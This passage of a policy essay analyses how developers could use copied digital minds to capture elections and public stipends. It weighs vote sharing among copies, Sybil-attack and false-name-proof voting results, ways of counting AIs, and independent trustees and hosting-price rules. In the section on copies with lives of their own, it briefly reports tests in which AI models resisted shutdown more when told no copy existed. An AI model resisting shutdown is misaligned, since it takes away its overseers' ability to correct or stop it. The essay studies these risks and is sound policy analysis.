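A developer could also easily build minds that only look disloyal. Suppose the minds vote on 100 measures, and only five matter to the developer. It could design them to support it on those five and vote against its stated position on 40 percent of the other 95. They would then dissent on 38 of the 100 measures and easily pass a test based on how often they dissent.

The authority might respond by testing only the important measures. But it would have to identify them, and the developer has a strong incentive to mislead the authority, for example by loudly opposing measures it does not care about. Even real dissent among the minds on the important measures might not change the result. If 46 percent of the 10 million minds and all 750,000 human voters in A voted against the developer, the developer would still win by about 50,000 votes.

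Evidence about how the developer built the minds would be more useful than evidence about how they vote. Training records, internal messages and former employees could show whether anyone had tried to make the minds loyal. Comparing successive models might also help. If the developer changed its position on a tax, and its next generation of minds adopted the new position while older minds in the same circumstances did not, the simplest explanation would be that the developer had chosen the newer minds' opinion.

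These methods still depend on inspectors who understand the systems nearly as well as the developer does. Bostrom and Shulman raise the same problem with "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Building them together fails if one side cannot detect a flaw that the other has hidden.

### Engineered consent and human upbringing

An AI's loyalty could be real and still come from its developer's design, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with that loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with work, holding that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. But they do not think consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult, because its maker may have engineered that consent. An unusually compliant mind might also copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted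 such workers.

They say that designing AIs with specific motivations is "not generally wrong", although particular ways of doing it may be. They even recommend designing AIs that are likely to approve of having been created. But they also judge a design by how the mind's life goes, so in their view a mind's later approval does not excuse a maker who could expect its life to go badly.

This does not carry over directly to voting, because engineered consent mainly hurts the mind that gives it, whereas an engineered vote also affects everyone else in the electorate. A digital mind could be happy, well treated and glad to exist while its vote helped its developer govern people who had no part in making it. Protecting the mind's welfare would not protect those people. Bostrom and Shulman partly address this with a separate preference for creating minds whose combined wishes do not strongly conflict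 with those of the existing population, and they give it more weight when the new minds would have more power.

A developer could reply that human values come from outside too. Parents teach children their politics and religion, and schools teach them to love their country. A woman who supports her father's party because she grew up hearing him praise it still gets to vote. The developer might say that if a mind's values are its own once it holds them, it should not matter who put them there.

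This reply is right about the individual mind. The origin of a conviction does not show that someone else controls the person holding it, and a rule that required self-made values would disqualify everyone. However, parents are much worse at producing loyal voters than a developer would be. Raising a child takes about twenty years, the child also hears from friends and teachers, and many children end up voting against their parents, so having children is not a sensible way to win an election. A developer could produce 10 million supporters at once, much more reliably, and the supporters' work might cover the cost.

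These are differences of degree. A government that runs every school and punishes dissenting teachers is closer to the developer than to an ordinary parent. Bostrom and Shulman expect technology to allow fairly fine control of human motivation as well, and they list governments that coerce people into loyalty among the dangers. If an employer could give its workers a drug that made them adore the company, people would probably want to discount those workers' votes for a while, but they would be much less willing to take the vote away for life. A rule for digital minds should apply to such humans too.

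Perhaps the most important difference between a strict upbringing and a developer's design is whether the values can change. A person raised strictly can usually reconsider after leaving home, but a developer might build loyalty that no experience or argument could weaken. Bostrom and Shulman warn that some changes to a mind's motives make it unwilling to reverse them. Inspectors could look for this by letting copies of a mind live for a time among people who disagree with the developer and checking whether any copies change their views. Agreement at the end would prove little, since the developer may be right, but a mind whose support stayed the same whatever it learned would be a poor candidate for a vote. The developer could also fake this by building minds that waver when tested.

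Because every such test is fallible, an electoral law could also extend the owner cap to makers, by limiting the total number of votes that minds from any one maker may cast, whoever owns them now. With a limit of one vote for every hundred human voters, the developer's minds would have 75,000 votes in total in the ten-province country, whatever their reasons for agreeing. But each of the 10 million minds, including any that were fully independent, would have less than a hundredth of a vote. The law could reduce this unfairness by releasing each mind from the limit once it had lived and worked outside the developer's reach for years.

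## Votes and shares that do not grow when a mind is copied

A limit on each maker's votes treats all of a developer's minds alike, including any that it built separately at great expense. Because copying is the cheap way to multiply supporters, the law could deal with copying directly. It would need to ensure that making a copy does not raise the total claim of the copy group, meaning all the minds copied from one original, including copies that have since changed. In the capture condition, one more copy would then add no entitlement, so the controller would pay to run it and get nothing back.

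### One vote for the whole group

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule under which a creator shares its own vote with its copies, so copying adds no votes. If k minds share the vote equally, each holds 1/k of it. If the billionaire in province A made 10 million copies of herself, she and her copies would share one vote. The rule does not settle which digital minds should vote in the first place, because an original with no vote has nothing to share. A stipend could work the same way, with one payment for each group of copies, however many minds live on it.

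Shulman and Bostrom mention the idea in half a sentence and leave open some details that matter. Suppose two copies disagree about an election and hold half a vote each. If the law always divides the vote equally among all members of the group, one of them can make 98 copies of itself, and its side then holds 99 percent of the vote. The law can prevent this by having each mind split only its own portion with the copies it makes. The 99 copies on one side would then share half a vote, and the other mind would keep its half. This rule also fits Shulman and Bostrom's wording better, since they have the creator give up its own voting power.

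Deletion raises a similar problem. If a deleted copy's portion went back to the survivors, a developer with ten copies, four of them dissenters, could delete the four and leave six loyal copies with the full vote. It would be safer to let the portion lapse, because the controller would not profit from the deletions. But each replacement for an obsolete mind would then need a portion from a living copy, so a group with high turnover would slowly lose its vote.

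### Why a clever voting system is not enough

Vote sharing requires the authorities to know who is a copy of whom. A voting system in which extra identities did not help would be much easier to run, and researchers have looked for one because identities on the internet are easy to create.

In computer security, this problem is called a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks that guard against a dishonest computer by giving the same job to several computers, a safeguard that such an attack defeats. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Even if every identity must prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, a participant with a hundred times the resources of the weakest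 legitimate one can pass as a hundred. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, it can pass as any number by reusing the same machines. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones also fails, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

Each of these failures has a counterpart in a census of digital minds. A developer with hardware for 1 million minds could show the inspectors a different million every week. If enrolled minds could vouch for new ones, the developer's first few would vouch for the rest. And a test of computing power would be almost useless, because the developer really has the hardware to run 10 million minds.

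The one defense Douceur does not rule out is certification by a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this works only if the authority gives each participant exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring it. Even perfect certification would not stop the developer from buying an election with 10 million copies. The extra identities in a Sybil attack are fake, but the copies may all be real minds, so each could legitimately be certified.

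Economists have asked whether the voting rule itself could remove the incentive. Yokoo and colleagues introduced the idea of false-name-proofness in 2004 for auction-like problems, and Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, settled what it means for elections in which each voter ranks a fixed set of options. He asked for three properties:

- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options symmetrically.
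- **Participation:** no voter ever benefits from staying away.
- **False-name-proofness:** no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first.

Conitzer proved that a rule has all three properties exactly when it works as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same one of the two higher, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

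Almost no election could run this way. In a two-candidate race in the ten-province country, a candidate supported by all but one of the 7.5 million human voters would have a 50 percent chance of winning. With ten candidates, even a candidate whom every voter ranked first would win at most one time in five, because a random pair includes any given candidate only that often.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short argument that a repeated ballot never changes the result, for rules that have both properties and do not use chance. Suppose someone votes, and then a second, identical ballot arrives. If she cast it under a false name, false-name-proofness implies that she cannot prefer the new result. If it came from a real voter with the same preferences, participation implies that this voter cannot prefer the old one.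 Because both have the same preferences and never rank two options as equal, the result must be the same. The outcome therefore depends only on which ballots appear at least once. When two candidates both have supporters, swapping the candidates' names leaves that list of ballots unchanged, so a neutral rule has no basis for choosing either.

Conitzer had already ruled out neutral rules that do not use chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti reach the same conclusion while forbidding only repeated identical ballots, which exact copies would probably cast.

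There are a few ways around these results, but none suits a national election. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe rules for choosing any number of items from a list when voters judge each item separately. If the rules must also reward honest voting and leave every combination possible, an item needs either a single vote or everyone's vote to pass. Another approach is to make voting costly, as some blockchain projects do. At $100 a vote, 10 million votes would cost the developer $1 billion. Control of a national government might well be worth that much, and the fee would keep many poor humans from voting.

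Conitzer's theorem assumes that the authority sees the ballots but knows nothing about who cast them. Vote sharing falls outside the theorem only because it uses information about which ballots come from copies of the same mind. A country therefore needs a register of copying whichever voting system it chooses.

### Why the square root does not help

A single vote for a group of 10,000 minds may seem harsh, so a legislature might compromise by giving each group votes equal to the square root of its size. The group would then have 100 votes, and each further copy would add less than the one before. But the developer could get 1,000 votes for the same minds by registering them as 100 groups of 100, with 10 votes per group.

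| Rule | One group of 10,000 | 100 groups of 100 | 10,000 groups of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root of group size | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One vote per group | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

No formula based only on the size of a registered group can remove both the gain from copying a mind and the gain from splitting a group into separate registrations. Suppose a mind on its own has one vote. Copying it brings no gain only if a group of two has at most one vote. But the two could register separately and get one vote each, so splitting brings no gain only if the group has at least two.

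Splitting undermines vote sharing more than any other rule, since the first split multiplies the developer's votes by 100, compared with 10 under the square-root rule. Vote sharing works only if the developer cannot decide where one group ends and the next begins. The groups therefore have to follow descent, meaning which mind was copied from which, because a developer can lie about descent but cannot change it by filing papers.

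### A fixed bloc of seats

A country could also give digital minds a fixed share of seats in its legislature, so that copying them would not change the balance between them and humans. Suppose the ten-province country reserved 20 of its 100 seats for digital minds and divided the other 80 among the provinces by human population. Each province would have 8 seats whether the country contained ten digital minds or ten billion. The US Senate protects small states in a similar way by giving every state two seats, whatever its population.

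If digital minds had a fixed bloc of 20 seats, developers could still compete for seats within it by running more minds. If the seats were divided in proportion to each developer's number of minds, a developer with 10 million would hold all 20 seats when it had no rivals, but only 5 once a rival ran 30 million. Suppose each seat is worth $1 billion a year to whoever controls it, and a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and earns nothing else. Two evenly matched developers would each run 5 million minds. Ten would run 18 million between them, at a cost of $18 billion for seats worth $20 billion. Humans would keep their share of seats, but developers would be running millions of minds to win seats.

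If a developer won all 20 seats in the bloc, it would need only 31 of the 80 human seats for a majority, while its opponents would need 51.

Combining the bloc with vote sharing seems better than using either alone. Each copy group in the bloc would share one vote, so a developer would gain nothing by running more copies. Mistakes about who is a copy of whom could not reduce the number of seats humans hold outside the bloc.

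The minds might still object that 20 seats were too few if they made up 99 percent of the population. Jeff Sebo, who directs New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, says in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds* that members of a political community have a right to have their interests represented and even a right to take part. He asks whether AI systems with a stake in a community should have some of these rights too. A fixed bloc of seats gives the minds some representation, but each mind's share of it shrinks as the population grows. The bloc also may not last, because a very large population of capable minds could eventually demand a different constitution. To preserve human protections in general, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of minds with good lives who want to keep the arrangement. Designing minds to be loyal to a constitution is less worrying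 than designing them to be loyal to a company, but companies would probably be the ones designing them.

### What counts as one mind

Giving each copy group one vote assumes that the group is the right thing to count. In a current AI system, the weights are the numbers that training produces, and an instance is one running copy of them. Several instances may together maintain a lasting character, with a name and a memory that carry over between tasks.

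*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it is to count AIs. A user lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the chain has been using a defense contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and whether the agent and its seventeen copies are one actor or eighteen.

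In an election, the number of votes digital minds get depends almost entirely on the unit counted. Suppose the developer's 10 million minds in province A are instances of four sets of weights, all adapted from one original, and that they maintain 2 million lasting characters.

| Unit | Votes for the developer's minds | How the developer could get more |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | 10 million | Start more instances on election day |
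| Lasting character | 2 million | Give more instances a name and a memory |
| Set of weights | 4 | Adjust the weights slightly and call the result a new model |
| Copy group | 1 | Train a new original, or hide a shared origin |

Instances are a poor unit for votes and shares because they come and go in minutes, and a single conversation can move between chips on different continents. The lasting character is probably closest to what people mean by a person, since it remembers, makes friends and keeps promises, but a developer can create a new one almost for free. The number of copy groups is the hardest to inflate, because each new group needs a separately trained original, which costs a lot and leaves records of the chips and power used. The law could therefore treat all of a developer's minds as one group unless the developer proved that it had trained them separately.

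Arbel and colleagues, who are concerned with liability for harm, recommend a different unit. They say liability requires two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty lands on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each is happy as long as either succeeds, the law must treat them as one and punish both.

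Counting minds by their goals makes sense for penalties but not for votes. It would repeat the mistake of the dissent test by taking votes from minds because they want the same things, which nobody would do to human twins.

To find these units, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would own property and face lawsuits in its own name, and could act only by using a digital certificate that identified it. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, since a disloyal partner could take the company's money. Companies that chose partners badly would run out of money and close, leaving those with coherent goals. Something like this may soon exist, since CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent its congress a bill in May for "Automated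 Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

Such companies would be a bad basis for voting, for the same reason as Newark's 31 LLCs. The risk of losing its assets gives a company a reason to be honest about its boundaries, but giving each company a vote would create a reason to split it.

### Weighting votes by similarity

If descent is hard to prove, an election authority might instead give less weight to minds that closely resemble each other. It could ask each mind 1,000 yes-or-no questions about its opinions and tastes, and make any minds that agreed on more than 900 of them share a vote. Exact copies would then get one vote in all.

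The developer could quickly evade this. It would have every copy keep the few opinions that mattered to the developer and answer 300 other questions at random, such as whether it likes jazz. Any two copies would then agree on about 850 answers, and nearly all 10 million would count as separate voters. If the authority lowered the threshold to 800, the developer would randomize more answers, and more humans from close-knit towns and churches would have to share votes with their neighbors.

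Comparing the minds' goals instead of their tastes would be more relevant, but Arbel and colleagues explain why that is difficult. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one, and nobody can yet read the goals reliably from the weights. Similarity might still be a reason to investigate. If two minds that supposedly had separate origins gave the same odd answers to hundreds of questions, inspectors should ask to see the training records.

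### Copies with lives of their own

Under vote sharing, the billionaire's copy who settled in province B would still have one ten-millionth of a vote after twenty years there.

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, examine the view, defended by David Lewis and others, that someone who will later split into two people was two people all along, sharing a body until the split. They describe six friends dividing a cherry pie. One says that doctors will split her into a hundred people next week, so she is already a hundred people and should get the whole pie. If a sixth of the pie is worth 32 units of enjoyment and each further sixth is worth half as much as the one before, giving her the whole pie instead of an equal share means the other five lose 160 units in total, while her hundred selves gain 31 each, or 3,100. Anyone who counts everyone's welfare equally and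 wants the highest total seems bound to give her the pie. Briggs and Nolan take this as a sign that one of the assumptions must be rejected.

Briggs and Nolan write about sharing goods, but elections raise the same problem. If all the people someone will become already count separately, a billionaire who has booked her copying for December could claim 10 million votes in November. Lewis's answer to the counting problem was that people who share all their parts at a given moment count as one at that moment. Briggs and Nolan think this doesn't help a moral theory that has to add up welfare over whole lives. It suits an election much better, because an election happens on a particular day, and in November the billionaire would have one vote.

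In December, however, Lewis's method would count her and each of her copies separately, since they no longer share any parts. It therefore supports the copy in province B. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, but after twenty years the second description is hard to believe. Briggs and Nolan cite some philosophers who hold that survival depends partly on people's attitudes and their society's practices. That view would not help much here, because a developer can choose its minds' attitudes. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which some AI models resisted shutdown more when they read that no other copy existed, which suggests that those models cared about their copies to some extent. A developer could train its minds to care about their copies, and they would then accept a shared vote without complaint.

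The case for making copies share a vote is stronger if it rests on incentives rather than the claim that copies are one person. Identical twins each have a vote, which is harmless because nobody can create 10 million twins before an election. If incentives are the reason, a copy should escape sharing the same way it escapes the limit on makers, by living outside its controller's reach. Its share could rise to a full vote over twenty years, for example. But the group's total would then grow, and a billionaire who made 10 million copies that stayed loyal would have 10 million votes after twenty years. A country would therefore also have to limit how many copies could reach a full vote in any one year.

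### Credentials for humans and for minds

Vote sharing needs a register that ties each ballot to a mind and each mind to its copy group. The nearest existing idea is the proof-of-personhood credential, a digital token that an issuer gives each human only once, after checking an identity document or the person's body. The holder can use it to show online that one real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing which person. Ford, in *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology*, wants online democracy to rest partly on a layer of "digital citizenship" that can tell real people from the millions of fake accounts run by bot farmers. He warns that existing digital identity systems often exclude people or invite abuse.

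The check works for humans because a person has one body and can't stand in two queues at once. A digital mind has no such body, and copying it also copies any token stored with it. An issuer could lock the token inside a chip, but that would prove only that there was one chip. Douceur points out that schemes tying identity to hardware still depend on trusting whoever controls the hardware keys, and a developer might make its own chips.

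Credentials are still useful for the human voters' roll because they would make it harder for digital minds to vote as humans. A digital mind's credential can show that an issuer enrolled it on a certain date and, if the issuer also supervised the copying, which copy group it belongs to. The credential can't show whether the mind has interests that matter morally, or whether someone else controls its vote.

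Copying tokens would be less of a problem if copies of a mind shared one vote. If each copy group had one token that worked once per election, a million copies of the token would still cast one vote. But the developer could make sure that its favorite copy of the mind voted first, so the token would have to be divisible, with each mind passing on part of its own voting weight when someone copied it. The A-corp certificate is a model for this, because an AI manager could use it to grant limited powers to other AIs.

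The register would probably cover only one country. In the Sebo interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asks whether an AI made in the United States becomes a Chinese citizen if someone copies it to China. If the two countries did not share their registers, each might give the same group of copies a full vote. The gain would be small, because further copying inside either country would add nothing, and a developer with a copy in every country would gain about two hundred votes, one in each.

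## Independent trustees and protected accounts

A register of copy groups limits how much a developer's minds can claim, but someone still has to receive what they claim. Who receives it matters especially when the claim is for money, because a controller can spend money on anything, while a seat in the legislature helps the controller only if the legislator cooperates.

Suppose digital minds qualify for equal payments from the ten-province country's fund of $120 billion a year, and the developer keeps whatever its minds receive. The developer's yearly take is then

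P × n/(H + n)

where P is the fund, H the number of humans and n the number of minds. With 10 million minds, the developer collects $60 billion, which is exactly what the 10 million humans lose. With 30 million it would collect $90 billion, and each human's payment would fall from $12,000 to $3,000.

The formula assumes that the minds' money goes to the developer. Some human laws have sent people's entitlements to whoever controlled those people, and others were designed to prevent this.

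### Land for whoever paid the passage

Colonial Virginia used a claim of this kind to attract settlers. Each person who came to live there created a headright, a claim to fifty acres. The Virginia Company's 1618 charter, quoted on the genealogy site Genfiles, gave the land to those "at whose charges" the settler had made the voyage. Settlers who paid their own way got the fifty acres themselves, but if they could not afford the fare, the land went to whoever paid it. The Library of Virginia's *Research Notes 20* confirms that this happened in practice. Planters also claimed headrights for enslaved Africans they imported.

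The Virginia colony wanted more people and rewarded those who supplied them, so its rule arguably worked. A stipend for digital minds has a different purpose, and a similar rule would defeat it by paying the developer for creating the minds.

The charter also required a settler to stay for three years, but waived this for those who "dye after they are shipped". Whoever had paid the fare could therefore collect the land even if the passenger died on the way to Virginia. A lump sum for each new digital mind would have the same flaw, since the developer could collect it and delete the mind the next day. A monthly payment that ends when the mind stops running would be safer.

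Headrights also became separate from the settlers whose arrival had created them. According to the Library of Virginia's *Headrights*, holders could buy and sell them, some used them years after the settler had landed, and a merchant and a ship's captain might both claim a headright for the same passenger.

### People who collect benefits for others

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) sends some benefits to representative payees, who manage the money for beneficiaries who cannot manage it themselves. In fiscal year 2024, about 5.7 million payees handled $81.4 billion for about 7.7 million people, just over half of them children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). A payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, such as food, housing and medical care, and save the rest. Payees must keep records,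 and most of those outside the beneficiary's close family must report to the agency every year. The law bars the beneficiary's creditors from serving as payees, with some exceptions.

Few payees seem to steal. National Academies' *Most Social Security 'Representative Payees' Perform Duties Well* (2007) reports that the SSA had put the share of payees who misuse benefits at less than 0.01 percent. A committee of outside experts thought the known rate would rise to about 0.2 percent if the agency audited the roughly 40,000 payees with warning signs, such as a felony conviction or living apart from the beneficiary. That is still very low, but it probably leaves out dishonest payees who show none of these signs.

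The same committee called the agency's monitoring an "empty threat", because a dishonest payee could fill in the annual form with plausible figures. When someone complained, local staff often replaced the payee without establishing whether they had misused any money, so the same payee could serve again. In 2000, a television program exposed a payee who had misused $213,000 belonging to 146 people. The Social Security Advisory Board's *The Representative Payee Program* (2010) says the scandal led to a 2004 law requiring regular on-site reviews of some payees.

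Family members serve over 85 percent of the people who have payees, which probably explains much of the good record. The closest thing a new digital mind has to a family is its developer, so organizational payees are a better comparison. Organizations make up less than 1 percent of payees but serve about 10 percent of beneficiaries. Some were state foster-care agencies, which could take children's money without breaking any rule.

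### How states kept foster children's benefits

A child whose parent has died may receive Social Security survivor benefits, which average around $1,100 a month. When such a child entered foster care, the state often became the payee and used the money to reimburse itself for care it was already legally required to provide. Justin Kasieta, who lost his father at 13, says Michigan took about $18,000 of his benefits over three years. *End the Orphan Tax* (Kasieta, 2026), the website of his campaign against the practice, cites a federal research report with a national total of $179 million for 2018. That total included disability payments, and not every state had reported its figures.

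In *WA v Keffeler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this was legal. In 1999, about 1,500 of Washington State's roughly 10,600 foster children received Social Security benefits. The SSA's rules rank agencies last in preference as payees, yet the state was payee for almost all of these children. It credited each child's benefits to a separate account and drew on the account every month to cover its costs, which usually left nothing until the next check.

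The Social Security Act bars anyone from transferring or assigning the right to future benefits, and protects the money from "execution, levy, attachment, garnishment, or other legal process". Washington's highest court held that the state had broken this rule by acting like a creditor. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice David Souter reasoned that legal process means something like a court order that moves property from one person's control to another's, and the state needed no such order because it already held the money as payee. The state was also not a creditor, because the children had a right to free care and no law made them repay its cost.

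Souter also gave practical reasons. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which covers disabled children from poor families, stops when a child has more than $2,000, so many children could lose their benefits if the money were saved. This mainly supports raising the limit on savings. States might also refuse to serve as payees if they had to do the paperwork without reimbursement. That concern has some force, because many foster children have nobody else to serve as payee.

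The ruling allowed the practice without requiring it, and states later began to end it. The Center for the Rights of Abused Children credits Arizona with the first full ban, in 2023. In December 2025, the federal agency that oversees child welfare wrote to the governors of the 39 states that still took survivor benefits (ACF, 2025). By July 2026, 30 states had ended or substantially reformed the practice, according to the federal policy notice *30 States Have Ended the “Orphan Tax”* (OFA Peer TA, 2026). In November, the federal health department reported that 41 states had ended it (HHS, 2026).

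These reforms are narrower than the totals suggest. Michigan's new law took effect in October 2026, but Mencarini (2026), in *Michigan under pressure to end 'orphan tax' on benefits for foster youth*, reports that it saves only part of the money for the children. In Michigan Public's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026), ACF head Alex Adams estimates that survivor benefits come to only about $34 million a year nationwide. If that is right, most of the $179 million was probably disability money, which is harder to protect because of the $2,000 limit. Kasieta says Adams has since promised to stop states from taking disability money too, but Congress has not written any of this into law, so a later administration could allow it again.

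States may also have given up the survivor benefits so quickly because they were worth so little, less than one percent of child welfare spending by Adams's estimate. A province that had grown used to $60 billion a year would resist much harder, so it would be easier to decide who receives the minds' money before there are many minds.

### The parts of a protected claim

The Washington case suggests that a law on payments to digital minds would need to make the payee independent of the controller. This rules out the controller's staff, subsidiaries and main suppliers, as well as a provincial government that runs the minds itself. As payee, A's government would be like a state that takes federal benefits from its foster children, except that it would collect $60 billion a year from the national fund. The payee should answer to the national courts, or to an international body if the minds belong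 to the national government.

Social Security applicants can name up to three people they would like to manage their benefits if they ever need a payee. A digital mind could do the same once it had lived independently for some time. If it chose earlier, it might name whomever its developer had built it to trust.

If the country paid its trustees a fee for each mind, they would gain from every new mind almost as reliably as the developer. At $100 per mind, 10 million minds would bring in $1 billion a year. A fixed budget that the government adjusts only every few years would weaken the trustees' incentive to favor more minds.

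A ban on assigning the benefit should be broader than the Social Security Act's, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it. It should void any contract in which a developer makes its minds sign away future payments in return for being created. It should also forbid the trustee from reimbursing a controller for anything the controller already has to provide. That rule would have stopped Washington State from using foster children's benefits to reimburse itself for their care.

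Each mind needs its own account, and if another company buys the mind, the account has to go with it. ACF's *Dear Colleague Letter on Fostering the Future Accounts* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for foster children. The accounts remain the child's property, and responsibility for managing them passes to someone else when custody changes. The law should also require the balance to return to the fund if the developer deletes the mind. If the money went to the developer or to the mind's surviving copies, the developer could profit from deletion, as it could with shared votes.

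Auditors could do better than the SSA's annual form. The National Academies committee recommended targeting the riskiest payees and testing debit cards that would record every purchase. Trustees for digital minds could pay for everything electronically, so that auditors could check whether the sellers belonged to the developer. The committee also found that payees seemed to misspend large back payments more often than regular payments, so an account that opens with several years of arrears would need closer attention.

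These rules keep the developer away from the money, but each human's payment still falls to $6,000 when 10 million minds share the fund. If the country instead put $12 billion of the $120 billion in a separate fund for digital minds, each human would get $10,800 however many minds there were.

Shulman and Bostrom make a more general case for dividing resources by a fixed share. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that benefit more from each unit of resources, and giving the minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. Someone who cared only about total welfare would find the split nearly as good as giving the minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. The ten-province country is not rich enough for its humans to live on 0.01 percent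 of its fund, so they would need a much larger share at first.

A separate fund would limit a developer with no rivals to $12 billion a year, and the developer would gain nothing by adding minds after its first. However, independent minds could lose a great deal. If 1 million of them shared the fund, each would receive $12,000 a year. If the developer then added 10 million of its own, each payment would fall to about $1,090. Rival developers would also compete for larger shares of the fund, as they would for seats in a fixed bloc. Paying one stipend per copy group would help protect the independent minds, as would requiring a bond for each new mind, based on the payments it would draw.

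### When the landlord sets the rent

A developer can still take the money by overcharging for something the mind needs, such as hosting. If a mind can run only on its developer's servers, the developer can charge $6,000 a year for hosting that costs $1,000. An honest trustee would pay, because otherwise the mind would stop. The bill would be real, the auditors would find nothing wrong, and no one would have assigned any benefit. Hosting would probably count as what the SSA calls "current maintenance", the category that covered foster care in Washington.

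The table shows how different rules would affect the developer's profit on 10 million minds, each with a payment of $6,000 a year. It leaves out anything the minds earn by working.

| Rule | Yearly charge per mind | Developer's profit per mind | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the payments itself | $6,000 | $5,000 | $50 billion |
| Independent trustee, developer sets the price | $6,000 | $5,000 | $50 billion |
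| Right to move to another host | $1,500 | $500 | $5 billion |
| Price cap at cost plus 10 percent | $1,100 | $100 | $1 billion |
| Same cap after hosting costs halve | $1,100 | $600 | $6 billion |
| Payment in computing time, bought at cost | $1,000 | None | None |
| Controller must host for free | None | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $10 billion |

On its own, an independent trustee makes no difference to the developer's profit. It helps only if the trustee can refuse the price.

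A right to move limits what a host can charge to the price elsewhere plus the cost of moving. The table assumes a rival charges $1,100 and moving costs the equivalent of $400 a year. If moving cost $4,900 or more, the developer could take the whole payment again, so it would try to make moving difficult, for example by designing minds that run only on its own chips.

Moving a mind means sending its weights and its personal memories to the new host. If millions of minds share the same weights, only the first move to a host has to include them, and later moves need only the memories, so a developer would fight hardest over the first one. The law would also have to make the old host stop running the mind once it had moved. Otherwise two copies would have a claim to the same account.

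Some minds would stay with their developer whatever the price, because it had made them loyal. A trustee should probably not move a mind against its will merely to save money, but a trustee who managed a million accounts could bargain for all of them, and the minds willing to leave would make the threat to leave credible. This would not work if the developer or the government owned every data center that could run the minds.

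A country without competing hosts could cap the price of hosting. If the cap were the developer's own cost plus 10 percent, the developer would profit from higher costs, and could inflate them by renting chips from a subsidiary at a high price. A cap based on what hosting costs an efficient company elsewhere would be better. The cap would also have to cover every compulsory charge, because the developer might otherwise add a fee for memory or for the license to the mind's weights. It would have to fall as hardware got cheaper, or the developer's profit would grow each year.

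A price cap also wouldn't stop the developer from running each mind at half speed, which would need about half as much hardware, and charging the same amount. This is a reason for the government to entitle each mind to a certain amount of processing, provided by any approved host, instead of giving it dollars. Shulman and Bostrom expect that humanlike digital minds could run thousands of times faster than people if they had enough hardware, and they cite an estimate that doubling the speed would take nearly twice as much of it. On that estimate, a given amount of processing would give a mind about the same amount of experience at any moderate speed.

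Paying in computing time would prevent overcharging, since the money would never reach the mind's account. But if the minds work for the developer, the public would be paying $10 billion a year to run the developer's workforce. The government could limit the entitlement to the hours when a mind was not working. But inspectors would find these hours hard to check, because a mind that spent its free time learning accountancy would also become more useful to its employer.

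The best solution may be to charge hosting to whoever controls the mind. A developer would pay for a mind's upkeep for as long as it decides whether the mind runs, just as states must provide foster care, and the mind's payments would accumulate in the mind's own account. The developer would then have no reason to make minds for the stipend, since each would cost it $1,000 a year and bring in nothing. After three years a mind would have $18,000, about what Michigan took from Kasieta and enough for about sixteen years of hosting with the rival that charges $1,100 a year.

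The savings could also protect the mind from deletion. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds very often, and argue that a mind that could live for a long time but will soon die might have an especially strong claim to resources. If a developer wanted to delete a mind, the trustee could pay from the account to run it on another host. This would require a right to leave and notice before any deletion. The account also could not have a savings limit like SSI's $2,000, which a mind would reach in four months at $6,000 a year.

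However, saving the payments does little for a mind whose developer never releases it. The trustee could spend part of the account on extras that the developer did not have to provide, as Washington State occasionally did when it bought foster children computers or sports equipment. A smaller stipend would also leave the developer less to take. If a separate $12 billion fund paid each of 10 million minds $1,200, a developer that took the whole stipend and paid for hosting would keep only $200 per mind. But a stipend that small would leave the mind almost nothing beyond its hosting.

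### A guardian for minds without a vote

The country could give a trustee control of the digital minds' political power, as it could with their money. Until the minds could safely vote, someone other than their controller would represent them, either as an independent guardian or in reserved seats in the legislature. The law would fix the number of seats, so creating more minds would not increase it.

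The developer would then try to influence the guardian. If the guardian controlled 20 of the 100 seats, bribing one person would be much cheaper than running 10 million minds at $10 billion a year. Spreading the seats among several representatives with different terms would make this harder. Alternatively, the guardian could have no vote but be able to speak in the legislature, inspect data centers, sue on behalf of minds and delay bills about how they are treated. This would protect the minds less, because a majority could still overrule the guardian, but a captured guardian could not decide who governs.

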